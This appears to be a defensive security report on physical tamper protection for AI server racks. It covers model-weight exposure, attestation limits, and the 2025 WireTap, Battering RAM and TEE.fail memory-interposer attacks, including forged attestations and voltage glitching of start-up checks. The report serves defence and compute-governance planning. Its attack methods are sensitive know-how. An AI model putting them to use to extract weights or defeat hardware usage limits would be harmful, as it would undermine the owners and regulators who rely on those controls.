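# Physical tamper protection for server racks and data-centre floors

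## What tamper protection does and what is inside an AI rack

Physical tamper protection is the set of seals, barriers, sensors and automatic reactions that guard a machine against people who can physically reach it. In a data centre that runs artificial intelligence (AI) models, it mostly needs to protect information: the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), users' prompts and documents, and the cryptographic keys that keep the weights and user data secret. Network security and encryption protect this information from remote attackers but do less against someone with physical access to the rack.

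A technician left alone with an open AI server for ten minutes could remove the storage drives and, on some machines, the memory modules. They could also plug a laptop into the network port of the management controller, a small second computer that staff use to administer the server. With the server switched off, the technician could swap a network card for a doctored one, or insert an interposer, a thin circuit board that sits between two components and copies the traffic passing through. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) lists signal probing, device cloning and implanted malicious circuits among the attacks that physical access allows. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an earlier attack, Hermes, which reconstructed a neural network without loss from the packets on PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its add-in devices.

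The memory of the accelerators (the chips that do the AI computation) is harder to reach because it sits inside the same package as the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) judge in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's chips, that opening the package to probe the memory is difficult and very likely to ruin the silicon. An intruder would not manage this in ten minutes beside a rack. The more realistic worries are that someone pockets a drive or plants a device.

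### Four kinds of protection

Staat and colleagues sort protective measures by what they do. Tamper evidence means that tampering leaves a trace that a later inspection can find. The foil under a medicine bottle's cap is easy to tear, but the next person to unscrew the cap will see the tear. Tamper resistance makes physical access slower, harder or more expensive, as the walls of a bank safe do. Tamper detection means that sensors register an intrusion while it happens, like the magnetic contact on a window that trips a burglar alarm. Tamper response is an automatic action after detection. For example, some cash-transport cases stain the banknotes with ink when a thief forces the lid, which makes the notes unusable. In a computer, the usual equivalent is zeroisation, the immediate erasure of keys and other secrets.

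A seal across a server's lid reveals that a technician has opened it only if somebody checks the seal, preferably before the server handles anything secret again. A locked steel cover might delay the technician for ten minutes, but not for a weekend. A lid switch raises the alarm at once, but a guard still has to get there. Automatically erasing the server's cryptographic keys needs no guard, but a false alarm then also stops the machine. Small devices such as hardware security modules, which hold such keys in a tamper-protected case, can combine several of these measures. In 2021, Staat and colleagues considered protecting larger and less tightly sealed systems an open issue, and an AI rack is much larger than the single server they tested.

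How much tamper protection a rack needs depends on what its owner has to show. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) is the technical volume of a proposal for hardware that lets AI developers prove how they use their chips. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough for verification, as long as nobody could open a large number of devices unnoticed. It is not enough to enforce a promise about future use, because the owner could openly disable the monitoring hardware and carry on. They therefore want a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before the owner can do this. Tamper evidence also falls short for protecting secrets such as model weights, because a broken seal may be found only after somebody has copied them.

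### The rack, from the chip outwards

A current example is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs), which the chip designer NVIDIA lists as in full production. Each accelerator, a Rubin GPU, has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips beside the processor in one package. The 72 accelerators together hold 20.7 terabytes of HBM. Two accelerators and one CPU share a circuit board. Each CPU has up to 1.5 terabytes of separate memory, which Tom's Hardware reports comes on eight modules. Staff can replace these modules but not the HBM.

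Two such boards go into a tray, the flat metal unit that slides into the rack, so each tray carries four accelerators. Their combined 1,152 gigabytes of HBM can hold a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. A thief could therefore find a model's complete weights in one tray, at least while the power is on, since HBM loses its contents without power, though drives do not. The tray also contains network cards, drives and a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles networking, storage and security. Petrie and Aarne count eight drive slots in the NVL72 trays of 2025, some of them possibly empty. They suggest plugging monitoring hardware into a spare slot, but an attacker could also plug in hardware there.

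According to NVIDIA's technical description of the platform, a tray takes about five minutes to assemble, against more than an hour and a half for the previous generation, because the new tray has no internal cables. The tray's connectors join automatically as it slides into the rack, and two hoses carry the coolant, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. Swapping a tray takes about five minutes, according to a trade article, Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*. This design makes repairs easier, but it also means that ten minutes is enough for an intruder to exchange one tray for another. It probably helps inspectors too, since a tray without loose cables has fewer places to hide a foreign part.

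The accelerators exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own high-speed connection. GIGABYTE's version of the rack, the *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, has 18 compute trays, nine NVLink switch trays and four cartridges of NVLink cable. NVIDIA's product page lists the total NVLink bandwidth as 216 terabytes per second, while its June 2026 datasheet lists 260. NVLink lets software treat the rack as one large accelerator and spread a model over many trays, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Staff can replace a switch tray while the rack is running, so people reach inside it during normal operation.

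The management controllers are a second way in. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper, write that a technician who logs in to one can see and operate the server as if from a local screen and keyboard, control its power, and update firmware, the built-in code that starts and runs each component. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware* page, two switches at the top of the previous-generation rack join the controllers of all the trays into one management network. The power equipment can have a controller too. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* shows a management port on the front of each power shelf in a smaller sister system.

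Power shelves convert the building's alternating current and feed it to a bus bar, a thick metal conductor running down the back of the rack. GIGABYTE specifies four 110-kilowatt shelves and a 54-volt bar that carries up to 5,000 amperes. In the sister system, four shelves of that size deliver at most 220 kilowatts, because half of them are spares. The previous 72-accelerator rack drew about 120 kilowatts. For the new one, NVIDIA's planning figure of 40,000 accelerators in a 100-megawatt site works out at 180 kilowatts per 72 accelerators, but this is a share of the whole site's supply, not a rating for the rack. Nearly all the power a rack draws turns into heat, which is carried away by water that enters at 45°C. Any enclosure around the rack has to let pipes, power and network cables through.

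The complete rack is 2.3 metres high, 60 centimetres wide and 1.2 metres deep, and weighs around 1,800 kilograms. It is too big and heavy to carry out unnoticed, but someone in the aisle behind a previous-generation rack could reach the coolant pipes, the NVLink cable cartridges and the bus bar without pulling out a tray. NVIDIA's standard building block is eight racks, or 576 accelerators, and the 100-megawatt site would have about 555 racks.

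### Where the data is unencrypted

An accelerator's arithmetic circuits need the real weights and user data, because encrypted numbers look random and multiplying them gives a useless result. (Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on encrypted data, avoids this problem but is far slower.) Gu and colleagues conclude that code and data must ultimately be in plaintext (unencrypted) in the accelerator's memory while it works. Weights stay exposed for a long time because, as Jain and colleagues point out, a serving system loads them once, at start-up, and leaves them in HBM for as long as the service runs. It also places them in large continuous blocks, in a predictable order, so a raw copy of the memory is enough to work out the model's structure and values.

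Confidential computing reduces the exposure by using processor features to isolate and encrypt a workload, so that the machine's operator cannot read it through software. Intel's and AMD's CPU versions encrypt the memory of a customer's virtual machine with keys that the operator's software never holds. NVIDIA's version encrypts the traffic that enters and leaves the accelerator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights and user data as protected the whole time, on the CPU, on the links and in accelerator memory.

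But memory can be protected without being encrypted. Jain and colleagues write that in NVIDIA's Hopper chips and their successor, Blackwell (the generation before Rubin), the hardware controls which code may read HBM but leaves the stored bits in plaintext, because encrypting every memory access would slow the chips too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) agrees about Hopper but says Blackwell encrypts HBM. Its experiments did not test this, because no cloud provider yet offered Blackwell chips with confidential computing. According to NVIDIA's release notes, at least one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic between the processor and memory, but that card's memory chips are outside the processor, so this does not settle whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. On its *Confidential AI Solutions* page, NVIDIA promises to protect Rubin's accelerator memory without specifying encryption.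 Someone planning physical security would do better to assume plaintext until NVIDIA is explicit.

| Where the data is | State with confidential computing switched on |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic circuits of accelerators and CPUs | Unencrypted |
| Accelerator memory (HBM) | Unencrypted on Hopper; sources conflict on Blackwell; unspecified for Rubin |
| CPU memory | Encrypted on Intel and AMD hosts; for Rubin racks, NVIDIA's list of encrypted paths covers links, not memory |
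| Link between CPU and accelerator | Encrypted |
| NVLink between accelerators | Unencrypted on Hopper; encrypted on Blackwell and Rubin |
| Drives, and network cables leaving the rack | Encrypted only if the customer or operator sets it up |

With confidential computing switched off, the two links in the table also carry plaintext. Jain and colleagues find that most model serving runs without the feature because of the added delay, which they estimate at roughly 10 to 20%. NVIDIA advertises near-native speed with the feature on for the Rubin rack, which may lead more operators to use it.

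### What a signed report leaves out

A customer who rents an accelerator needs a way to check that these protections are on. The check starts from a root of trust, a small hardware component whose keys and start-up code underpin the rest of the machine's security. NVIDIA burns a unique, unchangeable identity key into each accelerator during manufacture. When the chip starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. On request, it produces an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. For the Rubin rack, the customer can compare CPUs, accelerators, network cards, firmware, drivers and the workload itself with reference values from NVIDIA. If everything matches, the customer hands over the data.

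This catches some physical tampering. A counterfeit accelerator has no valid key, and a chip with altered firmware should fail the comparison. But an interposer doesn't change any firmware, so the technician can fit one, close the lid and restart the server, and the report will still be correctly signed and match the previous day's. The comparison doesn't check whether anyone opened the server or who had access to it. Researchers have read encrypted server memory with an interposer on the memory bus. AMD announces no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because it places physical attacks outside the scope of its product. NVIDIA's white paper covers basic physical attacks, such as a recording device on PCIe, but excludes sophisticated ones.

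The start-up check is itself vulnerable to physical attack. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who replace the firmware and then disturb the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip verifies the signature. On a device without protection against this, the check can wrongly pass, and everything the machine reports afterwards depends on that check. To learn whether anyone has opened a tray, its owner needs a seal that somebody inspects or a sensor that was running at the time. Attestation could send such a sensor's reading to a distant customer if the sensor is built in.

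## Deciding which attackers and goals to plan for

The choice of protection also depends on who might open the rack. A locked cabinet keeps out a curious visitor but not an operator who holds the key.

### Three goals

The most familiar goal is to keep secrets, mainly model weights, user data and keys, from thieves and insiders. Some owners also need to show customers or inspectors that nobody has altered the hardware. A less familiar goal is to stop owners from removing limits on the use of their own machines. For example, Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that lets an accelerator keep running only if it regularly receives a new licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The owner of such an accelerator controls the building and has the tools and plenty of time to remove the licence check.

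Tamper evidence is enough to show that hardware is unaltered, but protecting secrets and enforcing limits on use need different kinds of tamper response. To protect secrets, the machine has to erase its keys and data. Petrie and Aarne add that it must also reveal the intrusion, or somebody may load new secrets into a compromised accelerator. They suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that staff can investigate any that stop sending it.

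Erasing keys is a weak way to protect a limit on use. A designer could encrypt firmware that the accelerator needs and have the key destroyed when someone opens the machine. But Petrie and Aarne point out that attackers who obtained this firmware once could unlock all their devices, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. They therefore want tampering to disable the accelerator permanently.

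The goals also differ in how many machines an attacker has to open. Petrie and Aarne estimate that stealing data might take a single device, while escaping a licensing scheme might take thousands or millions. Random inspections are more likely to detect tampering when many machines have been altered. A 100-megawatt Rubin site would have about 10,000 trays. If its owner had altered 1,000 of them, an inspector who opened 50 at random and could recognise an altered tray would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If a thief had altered only one tray, the chance would be 1 in 200. Random checks can therefore support a claim about a whole fleet, but they are a poor way to protect a model whose weights fit in one tray.

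### Who might open the rack

A passer-by, such as a visitor or a cooling contractor, has a few minutes and little preparation. Locks, encrypted drives and a lid alarm deal with most of the risk from such a person.

Authorised technicians are harder to guard against because opening trays is part of their job. They can also come back many times and may know where the cameras point. But they often have no control over the server's software, and they have to avoid suspicion to keep their access.

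A hostile operator runs the building, employs the guards and controls the servers' operating systems. Customers who rent accelerators need to plan for this attacker, and so do regulators who want to know what the operator does with the accelerators. A company that keeps its own models in its own data centre does not, at least for protecting secrets.

A supply-chain interceptor opens the equipment before it reaches the data centre, or swaps a part before assembly. Seals and sensors that the owner fits on delivery come too late, because they would enclose the altered part. Protection has to start at the factory, and somebody has to check it on arrival, before the machine receives any secrets.

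A state can take any of these roles, and it can recruit the technician or pressure the operator. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a state subject to an international agreement may help design the monitoring hardware and could secretly add a subtle weakness, such as an enclosure that a particular laser attack can defeat. They think state attackers can probably compromise the best enclosures available, though they find the cost per device hard to estimate. Making a state's attack slow, expensive and hard to repeat is therefore a more realistic goal than making it impossible.

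### Attackers who must stay hidden

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they can avoid detection, from overt ones, who don't mind being seen. A company that breaks domestic rules is normally covert. It can involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might report it, and it can explain away only a few missing devices as lost. But the group can sometimes be larger. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped cars pass tests they should have failed. They expect that a state cheating in secret could involve hundreds of specialists.

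Tamper evidence deters covert adversaries because being discovered would harm them. It does not deter a government that openly abandons an agreement and, in Petrie and Aarne's scenario, assigns thousands of experts to remove the limits from its accelerators.

Thieves differ in whether they need their tampering to stay hidden. A technician who wants to keep copying data for a year needs every seal to look intact, but one who plans to leave the country tonight with a copy of the model weights doesn't care what the inspector finds tomorrow. Someone planning to protect weights should assume the second kind of thief.

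### Three cheap attacks on server memory

In 2025, three university projects either greatly reduced the cost of reading the traffic between a server's processor and its memory or extended the technique to newer machines. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, which made the attack look like a job for a well-funded laboratory. All three projects used an interposer, the thin board described earlier, to attack the confidential computing features of ordinary server CPUs. These features create an isolated area called a trusted execution environment, or TEE.

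Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, an attack on Intel's SGX, which shields part of a program in encrypted memory. Intel (2025) describes the interposer as passive, meaning that it read data without changing it. Some of the protected data had few possible values, so the researchers could build a dictionary that matched encrypted values to their plaintext. This can expose the keys that sign SGX attestations. The attack worked on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4, the older of the two common types of server memory.

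Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an active interposer that cost less than 50 euros. KU Leuven reports that it worked on both Intel and AMD servers. The Hacker News (2025) identifies the affected technologies as Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines, on systems with DDR4. The interposer behaved normally while the server started, which got it past the start-up checks, and later redirected protected memory addresses to places the attacker controlled. On Intel machines, this let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory freely. The attacker needs limited access to the motherboard, and KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes. It warns that the attack leaves no trace. If so, any evidence would have to come from something around the server, such as a seal,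 a sensor or a camera.

TEE.fail, by some of the researchers behind WireTap, extended the listening attack to DDR5, the newer memory type. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000 and judge the attack to be within a hobbyist's reach. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned. The attack needs control of the server's operating system as well as physical access. A hostile operator has both, while a technician may need an accomplice or stolen administrator credentials.

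On Intel machines, the researchers extracted the key used to prove that a machine's attestations are genuine. On AMD machines, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding to stop earlier attacks of this kind, but it hides the encrypted memory from the operator's software, not from a device on the memory bus.

These attacks work because the memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value under the same key. An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still notice when a value recurs, and can look it up if they have seen it before. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a software defence, identifies this as a major root cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. An older version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every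 write and resisted such attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up on servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

None of the three attacks read an accelerator's HBM, and none of the published tests covered the CPUs in NVIDIA's Rubin racks. But those CPUs also use removable memory modules, so it would be unwise to assume they are immune.

### How one stolen key affects other machines

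The greater danger to model weights is indirect and comes from forged attestations. When a customer asks an Intel server for an attestation, the server signs it with an attestation key. A second key, the Provisioning Certification Key, certifies the attestation key, and Intel certifies the second key. The customer checks that this chain leads back to Intel and that the machine's security updates are current. Chuang and colleagues extracted a Provisioning Certification Key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With it they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any attestation, including one for a machine with no protection.

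A customer who accepts any valid Intel signature cannot tell a forged report from a real one. Reports from honest operators therefore no longer prove much, even though nobody has touched their servers. An attacker could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home, and pose as a secure machine to a customer who is about to send out model weights, all without breaking into a data centre.

The stolen key does not decrypt what is already in other servers' memory, but some systems give many machines the same secret. Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential transactions, stored the same master key inside SGX on every validating computer. The researchers attacked one computer's protected memory and obtained the key for the whole network. An AI company that gave all its servers the same key for decrypting weights would run a similar risk.

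The attack also affects accelerators. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the CPU's protected virtual machine as its trust anchor. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's part of the evidence and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA chip. A language-model application then passed NVIDIA's check while running without any TEE protection.

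Even a perfect enclosure around a server can't prevent all key theft, because some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack exploited flaws in the chip's security processor and in the circuit that controls access to the chip's built-in secrets.

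### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA cover

Intel treats interposer attacks as outside the scope of its memory encryption, a limit it says it published in 2021. It says the encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no integrity or anti-replay protection, against someone with physical access. Anti-replay protection stops an attacker from putting old data back into memory. Intel therefore did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It kept this position after TEE.fail.

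As a partial remedy, Intel offers a cryptographic integrity mode, which checks whether stored data has changed, on its fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6 models with performance cores. Intel says this mode "can provide additional protection" against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. It makes no such claim for WireTap, and an integrity check alone would not stop a device that only listens. Intel also says the security company Fortanix reported a potential attack using an interposer that can replay data, and it excludes that attack too.

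AMD likewise plans no fix for TEE.fail, and SecurityWeek reports that both companies took the same line on the two earlier attacks.

NVIDIA aims to protect against more physical attacks than Intel and AMD do. In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur include interposers on DDR memory and PCIe among the basic physical attacks that NVIDIA aims to cover on Hopper and Blackwell. They do not draw an exact line between these and the sophisticated attacks they exclude. The goal has a clear basis for PCIe, where NVIDIA changes an input to the encryption with every message so that identical messages look different once encrypted. The paper calls the alternative "unacceptable" because repeated ciphertext could reveal something to an attacker. For the server's main memory, however, NVIDIA relies on the CPU vendors' encryption, which has this weakness. Since Intel and AMD exclude interposers, a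 buyer should not rely on NVIDIA's stated goal for main memory.

CPU vendors argue that server TEEs run in data centres, where the operator is supposed to provide the physical security. Chuang and colleagues reply that many services use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator, and that some blockchain networks admit any computer with a valid attestation, wherever it is located. Supporters of such services had often argued that physical attacks need expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory. That argument is hard to maintain now that the equipment costs less than $1,000. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls physical access exactly the threat that these features are supposed to guard against.

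Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers behind its own guards, and Intel had stated this exclusion years before the attacks. But it is a serious gap for customers who bought confidential computing to protect themselves from their cloud provider. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) described the mismatch in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* before the three attacks became public. The vendors leave physical security to the host, but an attestation does not identify the host, so a customer cannot judge the risk.

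A fix for existing chips looks unlikely. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update (a patch to the processor's built-in instructions) can change the memory encryption engine. In 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* noted that AMD had introduced mitigations for certain memory weaknesses, but that September *TEE Anchor* still called it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

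Some services accept only CPUs from a list of machines known to be in secure places. Intel likewise suggests that owners identify the machines whose certificates they hold, to show which machines they control. Such a list greatly reduces the value of a key stolen from a server outside it. It offers little protection if someone opens a server on the list, so those servers still need physical protection.

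The minimum protection below is based on these differences in access, secrecy and scale, and assumes that all drives are encrypted. It makes attacks by states harder but is not guaranteed to stop them.

| Attacker | Keeping secrets | Showing that hardware is unaltered | Keeping limits on use in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Tamper resistance, plus detection with guards close by | Seals that staff inspect | Unlikely attacker |
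| Authorised technician | Tamper detection with automatic erasure of keys and data | Seals that a different person checks after each visit | Tamper evidence, since altering many machines unnoticed is hard |
| Hostile operator who must stay hidden | Detection and erasure that the operator cannot switch off | Tamper evidence that outsiders inspect at random | Tamper evidence, for as long as discovery would deter the operator |
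| Hostile operator who acts openly | Detection and erasure that the operator cannot switch off | Tamper evidence; outsiders withdraw trust if refused an inspection | Tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator |
| Supply-chain interceptor | Tamper evidence from the factory onwards, checked before any secrets are loaded | Tamper evidence from the factory onwards, plus inspection of sample machines | Tamper evidence from the factory onwards, with the limiting hardware already inside |
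| State | Resistance, detection and erasure in several layers, with no key shared between machines | Several independent kinds of tamper evidence, plus random inspection | Permanent disabling, designed so that each machine takes a separate, costly effort to defeat |

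## Choosing the boundary: chip, tray, rack or room

Detection and automatic erasure both depend on a protected boundary, a surface that intruders must not cross unnoticed. Petrie and Aarne consider boundaries around a single chip, a circuit board, a tray, a rack and even a whole data centre. Data inside the boundary may be unencrypted, but anything useful to a thief must be encrypted before it leaves, so the choice of boundary determines where encryption is needed.

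### Five possible boundaries

The smallest boundary is the accelerator's package. An attacker would probably need something like a focused ion beam machine, a laboratory instrument that cuts and rewires microscopic circuits, to tamper with the circuits inside it. The manufacturer can add a chip-sized enclosure early enough to also protect the accelerator on its way to the data centre. But this boundary leaves out the CPU and its removable memory modules, the kind of server memory that the interposer attacks of 2025 targeted.

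A boundary around the board encloses two accelerators, their CPU and the CPU's memory. A tray holds two such boards, plus the network cards, drives and management controller, but NVLink traffic still leaves it through its rear connectors. A rack enclosure also contains the NVLink switches and cable cartridges, so NVLink traffic stays inside and data crosses the boundary only on the network and management cables.

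Unlike a chip, tray or rack, a room has people working inside it. Its walls and door can show who went in, but not what a technician did to a tray inside.

The table applies these options to the Vera Rubin rack. The surface areas are rough estimates. The rack's area is calculated from its outer dimensions, while the others assume a hand-sized chip package, a tray 45 centimetres wide, 80 deep and 4.5 high, and a room of 8 by 5 by 3.5 metres for NVIDIA's standard block of eight racks.

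| Boundary | What crosses it unencrypted | Surface | Accelerators one breach exposes | Retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | Weights and user data if confidential computing is off; nothing on the main links if it is on | 0.01 m² | 1 | No; the chip designer has to build it in |
| Board | As for the chip, but traffic between CPU and accelerator stays inside | Under 0.4 m² | 2 | Difficult, because cooling parts and connectors leave little space |
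| Tray | NVLink traffic if confidential computing is off; network traffic unless the operator encrypts it | 0.8 m² | 4 | Possible, for one tray model at a time |
| Rack | Network traffic unless the operator encrypts it | 10 m² | 72 | Possible around a standard rack, with openings for pipes and cables |
| Room | Traffic on cables leaving the room, unless the operator encrypts it | 170 m² | 576 | Possible, but may need building work |

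### Are larger enclosures quicker to build and easier to attack?

Petrie and Aarne argue that larger enclosures are probably faster to design and deploy, because designers don't have to fit them so tightly to a particular accelerator. This argument is convincing when the alternative is a chip-sized enclosure. They estimate that building security hardware into all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for developing the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for withstanding the most capable states, also warns that buyers have to raise security features with vendors before a chip's design is final.

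Racks change less often than accelerators. Petrie and Aarne suggest matching the enclosure to MGX, an open standard for rack and tray dimensions. The Vera Rubin rack uses the third generation of MGX, and NVIDIA promises a "seamless transition" from earlier generations. An enclosure made for Blackwell racks might therefore fit Rubin racks, if its cooling could remove the extra heat. It might not fit a competitor's rack, whereas a protected room could hold either kind. VentureBeat reports that AMD's Helios rack, for example, follows a different specification, Meta's Open Rack Wide.

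The claim is less certain for rooms. Thiergart and colleagues list facility construction among the measures that owners must plan years in advance. An existing room with solid walls may be the quickest boundary to set up, but a purpose-built room could easily take longer than a rack enclosure. Petrie and Aarne's argument is about design effort, and they give no building times for trays, racks or rooms.

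They also warn that a larger surface has more room for flaws. That is true of a single enclosure, but one large enclosure can have less surface per accelerator than several small ones. Enclosing the 18 compute trays and nine switch trays separately would create about 22 square metres of surface, compared with ten for the whole rack. It would also require 27 sets of openings for coolant, power and data. An intruder who got into one tray would reach only four accelerators, but a design flaw would repeat in every tray.

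Someone stealing model weights may need to open only one tray, but an owner who wanted to remove a usage limit from 10,000 accelerators would have to open every enclosure that holds them. That means 2,500 enclosures if the boundary is the tray, 139 if it is the rack, and 18 if it is a room of eight racks. Small enclosures are therefore much better for enforcing such limits.

Large enclosures also make repairs harder. The more accelerators an enclosure holds, the more likely one is to fail. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen the enclosure, so they suggest including spares. Using spares is simpler in the NVL72, whose accelerators all connect through central switches, than in the grid that links Google's TPU chips, where one failed device disrupts data routing. NVIDIA says the Rubin rack keeps running when only partly filled and sends traffic around an offline switch. An owner could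 plan to use 16 of the 18 trays and leave the rack closed until more than two had failed.

### Getting the heat out

Any enclosure has to let heat escape, and the amount is growing. Petrie and Aarne used 1.2 kilowatts per accelerator, the figure for NVIDIA's B200. *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, from Tom's Hardware, gives 2.3 kilowatts for the Rubin accelerator, up from an earlier 1.8. NVIDIA puts the whole rack's thermal design power, the heat the cooling has to handle, at 227 kilowatts in its MaxP setting. The accelerators would produce about 166 kilowatts of that, and the CPUs, switches and other parts the rest. NVIDIA adds that racks don't all need their maximum at once, which may explain why its site-wide planning figure is lower, at 180 kilowatts per rack.

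The heat does not depend on linking all 72 accelerators together. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives about 225 kilowatts for a rack of eight separate servers, each with eight Rubin accelerators.

The boundary can be kept small by running it between the chip and its cold plate, the water-cooled metal plate that presses against it. A protective layer there has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If 2.3 kilowatts leave through 16 square centimetres of silicon, a tenth of a millimetre of ordinary plastic would need a temperature difference of about 700°C to carry the heat, while the same thickness of copper would need less than half a degree. A plastic sensor foil therefore cannot be used between the chip and the plate.

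The alternative is to put the cold plate inside the enclosure too and let air or water carry the heat through the wall. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a block of metallised foam. Air can pass through the pores, but they leave no straight path for a probe. A radio sensor could also detect changes in the foam's shape.

Foam might suit an air-cooled server, but not a whole Rubin rack. If the air warmed by 15°C passing through, removing 227 kilowatts of heat would take about 12.6 cubic metres of air per second. The air would have to move at nine metres per second through the entire front of the rack, and the foam would resist that flow.

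Water cooling needs far smaller openings. If the water warms by 10°C, the rack needs about 5.4 litres per second, which can flow in through one pipe and out through another, each roughly six centimetres wide. The simplest design runs these pipes straight through the wall. An intruder might push a thin probe along a pipe, so Petrie and Aarne propose fitting a barrier inside it that, like the foam, blocks probes but lets the coolant through. The barrier would have to avoid clogging.

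They also describe a heat exchanger at the wall. One loop of water circulates only inside the enclosure and passes its heat through metal to a separate loop outside, so no pipe leads from the room to the chips. Heat flows only from warmer to cooler water, so the outer loop has to be a few degrees cooler than the 45°C that the trays expect. NVIDIA chose 45°C so that data centres could cool the water with outside air, and the exchanger would reduce the margin for doing so. The inner loop also needs a pump, which could fail inside the sealed space.

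### Power and data

Power has to enter a tray enclosure as 54-volt direct current, at about 170 amperes for the accelerators alone. A rack enclosure can contain the power shelves and the bus bar and let in only the building's alternating current. Disturbing a tray's supply voltage can make a start-up check wrongly pass, and a rack enclosure makes this harder for an intruder to do.

Power cables can also leak information, because the current rises and falls with the computation. Thiergart and colleagues require dedicated power conditioning for rooms that hold protected models, to prevent anyone from extracting information from the power line. The Rubin rack stores some energy to smooth sudden swings in its power demand. This may hide coarse patterns, but NVIDIA added it to reduce strain on the power supply and the grid, so it shouldn't be relied on for security.

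Data can cross a boundary safely if the sender encrypts it. Petrie and Aarne estimate the computing power this would take on an H100, a Hopper accelerator, by multiplying the bandwidth of each link by about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting all PCIe traffic would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, NVLink about 3% and HBM about 11%. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated circuits could encrypt more efficiently. Drawing the boundary at the package or further out avoids the largest of these loads, because HBM traffic then stays inside. The advantage is larger on Rubin, where HBM carries about six times as much data per second as NVLink, compared with just over three times on the H100.

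NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that confidential computing reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5% on a Blackwell server running a 397-billion-parameter model, depending on the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA ran the test itself, and the test did not cover a Rubin rack.

Encryption hides the content of data but not how much is moving or when. It also can't stop an insider from sending weights out over a permitted connection. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the group of machines holding the weights. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to leave.

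An encrypted link is also only as safe as the machines at its two ends. Petrie and Aarne propose a scheme for a cluster in which each machine encrypts everything it sends with one key and shares that key with every permitted receiver. Someone who breaks into one receiver can then read everything its senders transmit, including messages meant for other machines. One breached tray could therefore expose data from far more than four accelerators.

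### What Rubin's rack-wide encryption covers

Hopper accelerators exchanged data over NVLink unencrypted. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attacker could compromise this traffic. The answer was yes, but an analyser for NVIDIA's proprietary link may be hard to obtain, the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. Blackwell servers encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight accelerators, and the Rubin rack encrypts it among all 72.

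NVIDIA describes the rack as a unified security domain that includes its accelerators, its CPUs and the links between them. Its technical description names four components:

- NVLink encryption protects traffic between accelerators.
- NVLink-C2C encryption protects traffic between CPUs and accelerators, and from one CPU to another.
- PCIe integrity and data encryption (IDE) protects traffic to and from add-in devices.
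- The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a protected workload establish trust in a device before exchanging data with it.

A recording device on any of these links should capture only encrypted data. This makes a tray-sized boundary much more practical, because the NVLink connectors at the back of the tray no longer carry plaintext.

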